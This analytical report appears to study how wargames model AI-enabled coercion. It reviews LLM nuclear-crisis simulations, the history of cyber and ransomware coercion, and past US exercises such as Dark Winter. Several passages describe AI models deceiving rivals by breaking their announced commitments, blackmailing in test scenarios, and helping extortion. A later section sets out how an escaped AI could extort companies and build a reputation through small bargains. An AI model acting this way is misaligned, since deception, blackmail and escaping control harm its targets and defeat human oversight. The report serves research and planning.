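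| Model | Announcements that matched actions | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The models deceived in different ways. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once it moved to more serious actions, it usually went further than it had said it would, and its rivals did not adjust even though they could see its recent record. Gemini was unreliable at every level and described its unpredictability as an asset.

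Payne also argues that GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. His main example does not show this clearly. Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 bluffed by announcing a large escalation and then backing away from it. On the next turn it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose that action, which an accident turned into all-out war. The rival could not have used the announcement as a warning, because it saw each announcement only after both sides had acted.

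Rivals usually did not reduce their violence after a threat. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival reduced its level of violence on the following turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through, so the figure mostly describes one model. It also doesn't establish that the threats caused the restraint, which would require a comparison with how often rivals eased off when nobody had threatened them. Using nuclear weapons worked no better, as rivals eased off after four of the 28 turns of nuclear use for which Payne could measure a response.

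Even those cases were not concessions, since no model ever chose any of the menu's eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory at once, and its rival gained by continuing to escalate, even if it had promised to stop. In terms of the decision rule for coercion, compliance did little to reduce the expected harm, so even a believable threat gave little leverage.

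Two other features also encouraged escalation. A threat against cities counted in full towards territory only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave the players a reason to use one. The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, the leader was told that allies would defect one after another, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) makes a similar point about the extreme scenarios, and adds that Payne did not use the companies' top models. All three models tested are now well behind the best available.

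The players also had nothing to lose. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, suggests in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. If so, games between two models are a particularly poor guide to whether a human government would give in, because coercion depends on what the target fears.

### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

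League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, had expected their AI players to escalate from the start. In the first version, the two states avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players were calmer still and carried out no demonstrations. Red became more aggressive, and the players turned to nuclear weapons, only after the designers changed Red's orders.

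Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to training data in which, they argue, "escalatory reasoning is richly represented and de-escalatory reasoning is relatively sparse". Strategists have written much more about how to threaten a nuclear rival than about how to back down, so a model that imitates the literature will tend to threaten. Panda and Reddie also warn that games between AI models provide data about the models, not about the people who would run a real crisis. League and Dawson agree with that warning but think the game's objectives better explain the escalation.

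In Payne's results, behaviour varied with both the situation and the model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. In the same crisis about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond a warning.

The two explanations are compatible. Objectives may determine whether a model tries to win, while training data shapes how it tries. The calm games count against the strongest version of the training-data argument, in which models escalate regardless of their objectives. But there were few runs, and League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Their players had no set goals in the first two versions and could write any move, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu.

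Running one crisis in four versions, with or without a set goal and with either a menu of moves or free moves, could separate these effects. Each version would need several different models. As League and Dawson point out, repeating a game with a single model precisely measures that model's bias without showing that it is a bias.

Until then, a designer who has an AI play Red should assume that the wording of the AI's objective may decide the outcome, in CSIS's Red Kraken as much as in a nuclear game. If the designer instructs Red to prevail, Red's aggression comes partly from that instruction.

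### How far the evidence goes

The ratings below distinguish between what has happened to real victims, what researchers have produced in tests, and what wargame designers would have to assume.

| Task | Rating | Strongest evidence | What a game would still be assuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a company's network with little or no human help | Shown in the field | The Hugging Face intrusion; 23 of 23 completed runs on Zero Energy by the two Astra models | Success against any target it chooses |
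| Stay inside despite a capable security team | Only assumed | Hugging Face's defenders stopped the agents within days | Weeks or months of undetected access |
| Shut down a power or water system and restore it on demand | Only assumed | Skill at breaking into office networks | Control of industrial equipment, and the ability to reverse the damage |
| Trick an employee into handing over money | Shown in the field | The Arup fraud of 2024, which people directed | Deceiving a whole government that has time to check |
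| Shift public opinion | Shown in tests | About 16 points out of 100 with the best methods; in a follow-up with one model, about two-fifths of the shift remained after a month | Attention from an unwilling audience, and lasting effects |
| Persuade a cabinet to change policy | Only assumed | Survey experiments on the public | That officials respond as survey participants do |
| Help people to extort money | Shown in the field | Anthropic's 2025 case with at least 17 victims | That the same methods work on governments |
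| Threaten someone on its own initiative | Shown in tests | Blackmail in up to 96% of runs in 2025, and little or none in newer Claude models | That it would happen outside a contrived scenario |
| Bluff and threaten in an international crisis | Shown in tests | Payne's 21 games between AI models | That human leaders would respond as the models did |
| Obtain a political concession from a government by threats | Only assumed | None; no model in Payne's games made a concession | Nearly everything, including a promise that the target believes |

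## Whether disruption produces concessions

Governments have hacked one another for decades but have seldom won concessions by doing so. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examined 192 episodes of cyber conflict between states and found that 11 of them (5.7 per cent) ended in an "observable concession". Comment Central's critical review of the book, *Cyber strategy the evolving character of power and coercion*, quotes this figure. Ransomware criminals use similar techniques, yet many of their victims pay. A wargame designer who wants an AI to win concessions therefore needs to know what these criminals have that governments lack.

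### The record between states

In *Cyber Compellence*, the political scientists Jensen, Valeriano and Maness (2017) sort cyber operations into disruption (such as knocking a website offline), espionage, and degradation (damaging or sabotaging a system). They found that between 2000 and 2014, disruption and espionage did not visibly change the target's behaviour in the near term. The few concessions mostly followed American operations, often ones that degraded a system.

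Counting only visible changes misses concessions that governments make quietly or years later. It can also lead analysts to credit hackers with concessions that sanctions or military pressure produced, since powerful states seldom rely on hacking alone.

The choice of cases matters even more. The dataset includes espionage, although spies usually want information and make no demand. By 2016 it listed 272 major operations, 148 of them espionage. If espionage made up the same share of the 192 episodes and produced none of the concessions, about 13 per cent of the other operations succeeded. That is still well below Pauly's estimate of one in three for coercion by strong states, but many of the hackers may not have been trying to coerce anyone.

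Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied Russia, China, Iran and North Korea for RAND, and judged that Russia and North Korea were more likely than the other two to have used hacking to coerce. They found that states often deny responsibility, hide behind proxies and make no distinct threat or clear demand. The low success rate may therefore partly reflect how governments have used hacking. Clear threats might work more often, but perhaps not much more often, because coercion often fails whatever the tool, as War on the Rocks points out.

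*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) extended the data only to 2020, before AI agents could run an attack. The record gives reason to doubt that damage alone brings concessions, but it cannot show whether an AI-run campaign with a clear demand would win them.

### Why hacking makes a poor threat

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) identifies four requirements of coercion: a clearly communicated threat, costs that outweigh what the target would give up, credibility, and reassurance. It concludes that hacking alone has limited power to coerce but is more useful alongside a state's other instruments. War on the Rocks similarly argues that hackers who locate a target can save a special operations team days of searching but rarely decide the outcome alone.

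Communicating a cyber threat is difficult because a cyberweapon usually depends on a weakness the target has not noticed. A government can test a missile in public and still have missiles that work. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how announcing a cyberattack can spoil it, because the target can then repair the weakness or copy the weapon.

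An attacker can struggle to make a cyber threat credible without losing the ability to carry it out. Suppose it has one way into a grid operator's network, with an 80 per cent chance of causing a blackout. If it describes the flaw to prove this, engineers may fix the flaw before the deadline. If it gives no details, the government may think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real.

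The effects are also hard to predict, since malicious code may do nothing or spread far beyond its target. An attacker that means to black out one city for a day but blacks out a region for a month inflicts damage it wanted to hold in reserve. The target then has good reason to doubt that the attacker can stop the damage, even if it promises to.

Targets may also become more determined to resist. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment compares a present-day cyber campaign with the bombing of civilian power supplies, which has a poor record as a means of coercion. The political scientist Robert Pape attributes its lasting appeal to bureaucratic interests and political pressure for cheap solutions. In the decision rule, a first attack can reduce D, the harm still to come, by prompting people to buy generators and repair networks. It can also raise V, because giving in to an enemy that voters have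 come to hate does a government more political damage.

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a rare case in which hackers made a demand of a company and it briefly complied. The hackers, whom the US government linked to North Korea, wiped Sony's computers, published its emails and demanded that it withhold a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the film's Christmas release only after a message threatened physical violence at cinemas and the large chains pulled out. Within a week, Sony had arranged a smaller release.

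### Why ransomware victims pay

Criminals carry out many of the most disruptive cyberattacks, usually for money (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid about $4.4 million after a ransomware attack led it to shut down its pipeline.

The decision rule explains why such a payment can be reasonable. Suppose an attack costs a company $1 million a day and rebuilding its systems would take 20 days. Refusing to pay would certainly cost the company $20 million, and it sees a 20 per cent chance that the key won't work if it pays. The criminals' leverage is therefore $16 million, so the company should pay a ransom of $4 million. If good backups would let it recover in three days, the leverage falls to $2.4 million and it should refuse the same ransom.

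Several features make a ransomware bargain workable. The ransom note specifies a sum, a deadline and a way to pay. The harm is reversible, and the criminals can prove it by unlocking a sample file before the victim pays. A gang that plans to extort more companies also has a reason to provide working keys, because victims will stop paying if word spreads that its keys don't work. Money is a convenient concession because the victim can pay quietly and negotiate the amount.

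Even so, victims who pay do not always get what they were promised. The key Colonial bought worked so slowly that the company also relied on its own backups. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American medical providers, paid a $22 million ransom. The gang disappeared with the money without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and a second group then demanded payment for the same stolen data. A gang's reputation protects victims only while the gang expects to earn more from future victims than from cheating the current one. Promises to delete stolen data are especially hard to trust, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

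The 2017 NotPetya attack shows that a demand loses its force once victims learn that paying will not reverse the harm. The malicious code spread around the world and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but its design left no way to recover the files. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and a US estimate put the damage at $10 billion.

### What carries over to governments and AI

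| Condition | Between governments | With an escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear demand | Possible, but it makes the attack harder to deny | Possible, if the AI is willing to reveal itself |
| Reversible harm | Plausible for locked data, doubtful for wrecked machinery | The same, and other copies of the AI would also have to stop |
| Reputation worth keeping | Governments have long records, but anonymous hackers cannot draw on them | None at first, though it could build one through small bargains |
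| Cheap, private concession | Possible for money or a prisoner, unlikely for territory or an alliance | Possible for money, but computing power could help it attack again |

Criminals can stay anonymous and still earn trust by operating under a consistent alias. A government could do the same through a front group, but its demands would often reveal its identity. If unknown hackers demanded that American aircraft carriers stay away from Taiwan, most people would suspect China.

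The loss from complying is a greater obstacle. The company in the example pays $4 million to avoid most of a $20 million loss. A government that abandons an ally also loses the trust of its other allies and may invite further demands, so V can exceed even the harm from a long blackout. To learn where governments would give in, designers could start with smaller concessions, such as releasing a prisoner or postponing a sanction, and demand larger ones in later runs.

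An AI adversary with no record of keeping its bargains might build one faster than a human adversary could. If it extorted small sums from 500 companies in a month and released every victim that paid, the 501st would have good reason to expect the same. It could sign every message with the same cryptographic key to prove they came from the same party. But Change Healthcare's experience suggests that a record of honouring small bargains is poor evidence that an extorter will honour a large one, and a government would worry more than a company about what the AI would do with the payment.

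### What more expertise would change

Sulmeyer, formerly the US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, accepts that hacking has mostly disappointed strategists but expects AI to change this. He argues that three constraints have kept cyber operations tactical. Attackers have struggled to predict their effects with confidence, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important constraint, and the one AI agents will do most to relieve. States could then produce the broad, sustained effects they have so far been unable to achieve.

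There is good evidence that AI can reduce attackers' need for experts. AI models have broken into hardened practice networks without help, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents give people without expertise access to offensive hacking. The paper adds that tests now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

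Giving attackers more expertise may not increase the damage they do, because defenders can use the same technology. RAND researchers expect AI to make military networks more resilient in the long term, but they expect attackers to still get into some of them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. *Deception and Detection* (2026), in *International Security*, argues that AI strengthens cyber defence more than offence. Lohn reviews arguments on both sides and finds no single answer. Greater damage is a reasonable assumption for a game set in the next year or two, especially for equipment that owners are slow to repair, but it is less reasonable for a game set a decade ahead.

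Greater damage raises leverage only if the target believes that complying would help. Suppose an attack would cost the target $10 billion, and the target sees a 60 per cent chance of suffering it after refusing and a 30 per cent chance after complying. Complying would cut its expected loss by $3 billion, which is the attacker's leverage. If AI triples the damage and the probabilities stay the same, leverage rises to $9 billion. But if the target also comes to see a 50 per cent chance of suffering the attack after complying, leverage falls back to $3 billion.

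Expertise could also make threats easier to believe, by reducing the conflict between keeping a capability secret and communicating a threat. If an attacker has only one way into a system, revealing it lets the target close it. An attacker with five independent ways in, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, has a 97 per cent chance that at least one will work. If it reveals one to prove its ability and the target closes it, the chance falls only to 94 per cent. An AI that finds new flaws easily would therefore let a state demonstrate its ability to attack while keeping most of that ability.

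The same supply of flaws makes an attacker's promise to stop less believable, since the target knows the attacker could return by another route. More hackers, human or artificial, would not fix that. An attack can also have a strategic effect without winning a concession, for example by paralysing an enemy's supply system for a month. Sulmeyer's argument therefore supports assuming more damage in the near term, and perhaps more credible threats, but it does not establish greater leverage.

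### A game that records changed minds

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and their university partners have built a wargame that records whether a threat changes a decision. In the game, called Tantalus, three players lead imaginary countries and try to build up their mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. They can attack one another by conventional, cyber or nuclear means, or spy on one another. Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024) gives the length as 12 to 18 rounds, chosen at random, and each round has four phases:

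1. Planning: each player chooses an action.
2. Threats: players may threaten one another.
3. Revision: players who have received a threat about the action they planned may change it.
4. Execution: the final actions take effect.

Suppose Green plans to attack Orange's economy, and Orange threatens to retaliate against any such attack with ransomware. Green can go ahead or choose something else. If no attack followed in a real crisis, an observer could not tell whether the threat had worked or Green had never planned to attack. Tantalus records Green's plan before the threat arrives, so the researchers can distinguish the two cases.

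Letchford and colleagues wanted three players because deterrence fails in a two-player game where one side's loss is always the other's gain. A player in such a game benefits from hurting its opponent whether or not the opponent complies, so it has no reason to hold back. Red Kraken's contest for attack surfaces has much the same problem. Tantalus also allows several winners or none, which gives players a reason to avoid ruining one another. The 2021 design ruled out free chat so that players could make threats only in forms the researchers could record.

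Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, draw three main findings from 394 games with 1,090 players:

- Threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans.
- Players who planned a cyberattack were as likely to back down as those who planned a conventional attack.
- Players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack than when they faced a physical one.

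Booth and Reddie interpret the third result as resignation and conclude that governments are neglecting a tool that works. An earlier preliminary result from the project concerned threats to use hacking rather than threats against hackers. *Wargames as Data* (2023) reports that the risk of revealing a cyber capability may make players less likely to threaten its use.

The data don't fully support the advice to threaten hackers more often. Players chose when to make threats and may have made them mainly when they expected success, so additional threats could work less often. The game also made threats unusually credible. Players paid to issue a threat and received a benefit for retaliating if an opponent defied it, as Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*. A real government often loses by carrying out its threats. The players were also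 members of the public who risked points in an online game.

Tantalus also covers only deterrence. An AI that demands a data centre or the withdrawal of a fleet is attempting compellence, which may have a different success rate.

### Adding the threat step to AI games

Recent games between AI models lack a step in which players can make threats and then revise their moves. In Payne's nuclear crises, each side committed to its move before seeing the other's. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player strategy game in which moves are also secret and simultaneous. In all 46 matches that ended in nuclear use, the winner launched once and the loser never did. The paper attributes this largely to the rules rather than to a failure of deterrence, because the loser could not know that a launch was coming. With such a step, the loser could have threatened retaliation and the researchers could have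 seen whether the winner reconsidered.

The step would be simple to add to a game with human players. In Red Kraken, each member of Congress could privately record whether to send forces to Taiwan, both before and after Beijing made a demand.

Some players will change their minds simply because they get a second look. Tantalus offers a revision only to players whose plans match a threat, so it cannot measure how often this happens without one. An AI game could offer every group a revision but send the demand to only half. If 40 per cent of the players who receive the demand hold back forces they had planned to send, and 15 per cent of the others do the same, the demand accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points.

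AI players allow an even closer comparison because researchers can save a game just before the threat, then run it many times with and without the threat. They cannot reset a human player's memory in this way. The result would still describe only the behaviour of the model tested, under that game's rules.

To study assurance, a game needs one more decision after the revision. If the target complies, the attacker should be able to keep its promise or attack anyway, and the target should face the attacker again in a later round. Designers could then vary the attacker's hacking ability separately from its record of keeping promises, and see which changes the target's final decision more.

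## How assumed capabilities have misled past games

Capability assumptions are easier to judge after events have confirmed or contradicted them. This check is possible for four older American games, of which one was about a smallpox attack, two were about computer attacks on the United States, and one was about the bombing of North Vietnam. The Vietnam game's result was sound, but officials went ahead with the bombing anyway.

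### Dark Winter and the spread of smallpox

In June 2001, current and former officials met for two days at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The Center for Health Security, which grew out of one of the game's hosts, says the game was about the national security, intergovernmental and information challenges of a biological attack.

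The game's script survives as *Dark Winter* (2001), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense. Play begins on 9 December 2002, with 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 12 million doses of vaccine in the national stockpile. By 22 December there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people have died and the vaccine has run out. The players then see a projection in which cases grow tenfold every 17 days, from 3,000 in the first generation of infections to 3 million in the fourth, with a million deaths. The briefer's notes call these numbers "highly speculative".

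Epidemiologists disagreed about the tenfold growth. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports Raymond Gani and Steve Leach's estimate that each patient would infect four to six others overall. They attributed higher estimates, of 10 to 20, to atypical outbreaks. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed three. At that rate, with 100 people initially infected, quarantine alone could stop the disease if officials isolated at least half of the patients with obvious symptoms each day. In 51 outbreaks in post-war Europe and North America, the median was two, with a range of zero to 38.

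Dark Winter's designers used a lower transmission rate for Atlantic Storm, a smallpox game they ran in 2005. The UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Scenario Planning Assumptions* (2005) gives three new infections per case in the first generation and 0.25 in the second, after control measures. The table applies the different rates to Dark Winter's first 3,000 cases.

| New infections per case | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
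|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 (middle of Gani and Leach's range) | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 3, then 0.25 (Atlantic Storm) | 9,000 | 2,250 | about 560 |

With the lowest rates, the players would have faced a serious outbreak that was already shrinking. Any constant rate is also unrealistic, because people avoid one another and health workers get better at finding cases. According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), the designers based the game largely on an outbreak in Yugoslavia but left out the social conditions in which it developed. The Yugoslav authorities ended that outbreak after 175 cases.

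The vaccine shortage became one of the game's best-known lessons, as the title of CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) suggests. In the script, there were 2,000 cases by 15 December. At the script's figure of 100 contacts per case, vaccinating every contact would have taken 200,000 doses. Instead, the affected states had received 9 million because of growing political pressure to vaccinate more widely, and the armed forces and National Guard had 1.75 million. The shortage therefore depended on an assumption about politics as well as one about the virus. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but a planner who hears only that the country ran out of vaccine cannot judge them.

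Dark Winter also includes a demand, which the recent AI games lack. Half an hour before the end, the players learn that three newspapers have received anonymous letters. The letters give the United States one week to remove its forces from Saudi Arabia and its warships from the Persian Gulf, or face further attacks with anthrax, plague and smallpox. Each letter includes the genetic fingerprint of the smallpox strain, which shows that the senders had access to it.

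The letters made the threat of further attacks credible, but gave no reason to believe the attackers would stop if their demand were met. The attackers could not call off the epidemic, so their only leverage was the threat of more attacks. No later events were prepared for a government that withdrew its forces or for one that refused, so the players could discuss the demand but could not find out what either answer would lead to.

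### The Day After in Cyberspace

RAND's current Day After exercises, including Robot Insurgency, share a name and much of their format with exercises from the 1990s. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes one about computer attacks, which RAND ran six times for the Pentagon in the first half of 1995, with more than 170 participants. In the scenario, set in 2000, Iran tries to bring down the Saudi monarchy while the United States decides whether to send forces. Telephone networks fail in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and sabotage of uncertain origin causes train and aircraft crashes.

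Molander and colleagues acknowledged that they had built the threat by putting possible computer attacks, at their "high end", into one short period, and that there was no experience to check them against. They also had to assume how vulnerable American infrastructure would be by 2000. Almost all the players accepted that people anywhere in the world could carry out such attacks cheaply.

The report's summary lists low entry cost and the vulnerability of the US homeland among seven features that the exercises "highlighted", but the designers had put both into the scenario. The players' agreement shows that senior officials found the scenario believable, which is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the attacks were cheap or possible.

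Another finding changed with the scenario. In early runs, Iran made an open military threat, and many groups recommended major military action against it. The designers then toned down Iran's military moves and strengthened the domestic opposition to intervention, and many groups found it much harder to recommend anything decisive. Molander and colleagues describe the unexplained computer attacks as paralysing some groups. The comparison suggests that ambiguity slows decisions, but the designers changed the military threat and the domestic politics together, so it cannot show how much of the hesitation came from hacking.

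Nobody carried out such an attack in 2000. The first blackout that investigators attributed to hackers came in December 2015, when about 225,000 customers in Ukraine lost power for a few hours. The closest parallel in the United States is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies have accused since 2023 of keeping hidden access to power, water and transport networks. That is preparation for an attack, and it came more than two decades after the date in RAND's scenario.

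The exercise was right about other things, including the difficulty of identifying an attacker and the government's dependence on private networks, but it was less accurate about coercion. Molander and colleagues thought that threats against American infrastructure might have "an extremely coercive value", but governments have since won few visible concessions by hacking.

### Digital Pearl Harbor and the price of an attack

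In July 2002 the US Naval War College and the research company Gartner ran a three-day game in which about 100 people, many of them from companies that ran American infrastructure, planned attacks on their own industries. Separate groups worked on electricity, finance, telecommunications and the internet. Participants had to work out how an attacker would cause a blackout, for example, and what it would take, rather than simply declare that one had happened.

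They estimated that a large coordinated attack would need $200 million, five years of preparation and intelligence that usually only a state has. They thought smaller groups could do serious local damage, but that spare capacity in the telephone network would limit the effects on that network.

These figures allowed the premise to be checked against later attacks. In Ukraine, the hackers spent months inside the power companies' networks before causing a brief regional outage, which fits the view that lasting national damage would take much longer. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage and probably cost its makers far less than $200 million. The 2002 estimate therefore looks too high for indiscriminate economic damage, although it may still be reasonable for a controlled attack on several industries at once.

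A designer can also use a budget to work out what AI would and wouldn't change, which isn't possible when starting from the assumption that "AI makes cyberattacks cheap". Suppose that $140 million of the $200 million pays for experts and $60 million for equipment, test sites and spies. If AI agents cut the cost of expertise by 90 per cent, the total falls to $74 million. More groups could then afford the attack, but a group without spies or a copy of the target's equipment still couldn't carry it out.

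In a survey after the game, 79 per cent of the players said that a strategic cyberattack was likely within two years, although this did not follow from their own estimate, and no such attack came. They had spent three days imagining an attack in detail, which may have made one seem more likely than their figures warranted.

### Sigma II and the bombing of North Vietnam

In September 1964, a month after Congress had authorised the use of force in Vietnam, senior officials and officers played Sigma II, a Pentagon game about bombing the North. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, took part. The capability in the game was real, and nobody doubted that American aircraft could destroy North Vietnamese bridges, depots and factories. The question was whether steadily heavier bombing would persuade Hanoi to stop supporting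 the insurgency in the South.

In the game, the Red team, Americans playing Hanoi, responded to the bombing by increasing its support for the war, and the United States was drawn into sending more of its own forces. The game's report concluded that bombing would not quickly end the insurgency, partly because North Vietnam, a country of small farms, had little industry to lose.

The United States carried out sustained bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 until the autumn of 1968, by which time it had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Under the decision rule, the threat was entirely credible, but the harm was small compared with giving up the aim of a unified Vietnam, which compliance would have required.

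Officials had some reason to discount the game, because its American Red team had guessed at Hanoi's resolve and another team might have guessed differently. But the belief that Hanoi would give in was also a guess, and no game had tested it.

The outcome doesn't show that bombing never coerces. Pape argues that American bombing was more effective in 1972 because North Vietnam was by then fighting a conventional offensive, which depended on fuel, vehicles and ammunition that aircraft could destroy. A designer who gives an AI the ability to wreck a country's networks faces the same question of what the target needs and what it is being asked to give up.

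### How a premise becomes a lesson

Rubel, who ran wargames at the Naval War College, argues that a game's result is valid knowledge only if the parts of the game that produced it resemble the real situation closely enough. Other results are artefacts of the game's simplifications.

One game can therefore produce both kinds of result. In Dark Winter, the briefings on quarantine and martial law used actual American law, and Oklahoma's serving governor played himself, so any difficulty the players had in dividing authority between Washington and the states deserves attention. The 3 million cases came from multiplying by ten, not from the players' decisions.

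Before play, a designer can check whether an assumption has fixed a result by asking what players could do to change it. If they could do nothing, the result is a premise, and the game report should not present it as a finding. In The Day After in Cyberspace, for example, no player decision could have made the attacks expensive.

Designers also tend to grant a capability without accounting for how hard it is to acquire. One slide in Dark Winter states that once attackers have the smallpox virus, there are "no major technical problems" in growing and spreading it. A later memo in the game says that making the weapon would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist group, which points to a state. Atlantic Storm went further and gave a terrorist group dry smallpox powder, made in a laboratory disguised as a small Austrian brewery. The former head of one Western biodefence laboratory thought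 that even experienced microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need about five years to learn to grow the virus.

Leaving out the time and help an attacker needs to make a virus is a problem in a game about threats, though not in one about hospitals, which have to treat the patients wherever the virus came from. An attacker that needed five years and a state's help to make one batch may be unable to repeat the attack, so its threat of further attacks is less believable. The state could also be deterred from helping, because it would have something to lose if the United States traced the weapon.

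Sigma II's Red team had a clear aim, which let the players work out why bombing might fail. In Dark Winter, the players learned the attackers' aim only half an hour before the end. Until then they could estimate what the attackers were able to do but not what would satisfy them. When players know an attacker's abilities but not its aim, they can discuss only defence, recovery and revenge.

A game's memorable outcomes then become more widely known than its caveats. A month after Dark Winter, Nunn told a House hearing that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med. The government later planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people against smallpox, which Scientific American describes as based partly on mock scenarios and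 mathematical models. About 40,000 civilians received the vaccine before the campaign faded. The anthrax letters of 2001 and the approaching war with Iraq also influenced the plan, so it cannot be attributed to Dark Winter alone.

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) explains that the game was designed to examine the challenges policymakers would face in a smallpox attack, which did not require a forecast of how many people would die. The premise of RAND's exercise was also taken as fact, though on a smaller scale. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) still called the problem largely hypothetical, but the headline of Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) stated the scenario's premise as fact.

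### Leaving a capability out because it is unproven

Planners who react to such games by allowing only proven capabilities can make the opposite mistake. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain's pandemic planning as an example. Influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

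A simple calculation shows how much that omission mattered. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 people on average, and 40 per cent of those infections happen before the patient feels ill. Even if the authorities isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear, each one still infects one other person, and the epidemic does not shrink. Isolating the sick therefore fails against this disease, though it would work well if patients became infectious only after they felt ill.

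Britain had considered new diseases but assumed that any outbreak would be small. The 2017 edition of the register expected an emerging infectious disease to cause up to 100 deaths, while an influenza pandemic might cause hundreds of thousands. The government had evidence for both figures, since recent outbreaks of new coronaviruses had caused few or no deaths in Britain, but not that the next outbreak would be similar.

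Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged extremely unlikely. This keeps speculation out but leaves little time to prepare for a capability that develops quickly.

AI hacking improved quickly in 2026, with the first success on AISI's hardest simulated network coming only eight months after the first on one of its easier ones. The evidence that spring would have supported a designer who wrote that no AI could get through a hardened network, but the game might have been out of date before anyone played it. Officials may keep using its conclusions for years.

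Whether it is worse to assume too much AI capability or too little depends on the decision the game is meant to inform. Assuming too much does limited harm in a game about backup power, because generators and trained engineers are useful in storms as well as cyberattacks. In a game about whether to strike a rival's data centres, the same assumption could help to start a war. Assuming too little does the most harm when preparation takes years, as with vaccine factories or replacement transformers.

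### What a game report should disclose

The main problem in these games was where the premises were disclosed, rather than secrecy. Molander and colleagues published their choice of "high end" threats and the changes they made between runs, but only in the body of a long report, while the summary presented the features as results. A game report should disclose its main premises in the summary, next to the findings that depend on them.

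| What to disclose | How it would have helped |
|---|---|
| The value chosen for each important capability, and the range of expert estimates | Readers of Dark Winter could have compared a tenfold spread with estimates of three to six |
| Whether the capability has appeared in the field, only in tests, or nowhere | Readers in 1996 would have seen at once that no attack like RAND's had ever happened |
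| The money, time and people an attacker would need | Digital Pearl Harbor did this, so later attacks could correct it |
| The adversary's aims, any demand, and what would end the harm | Dark Winter's players had only half an hour with a demand and no rule for answering it |
| Events the players could not change | Readers could have separated the scripted epidemic from the players' decisions |
| Changes between runs | RAND's readers could have seen that hesitation grew after the designers reduced Iran's military threat |

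Games about AI need two further entries. The first is the date when the designers assessed the AI's abilities, with the model and test they relied on, since an assessment from April may be wrong by December. The second is the full text of Red's instructions if an AI system plays the adversary, since their wording can decide the outcome, as it may have in the War on the Rocks games.

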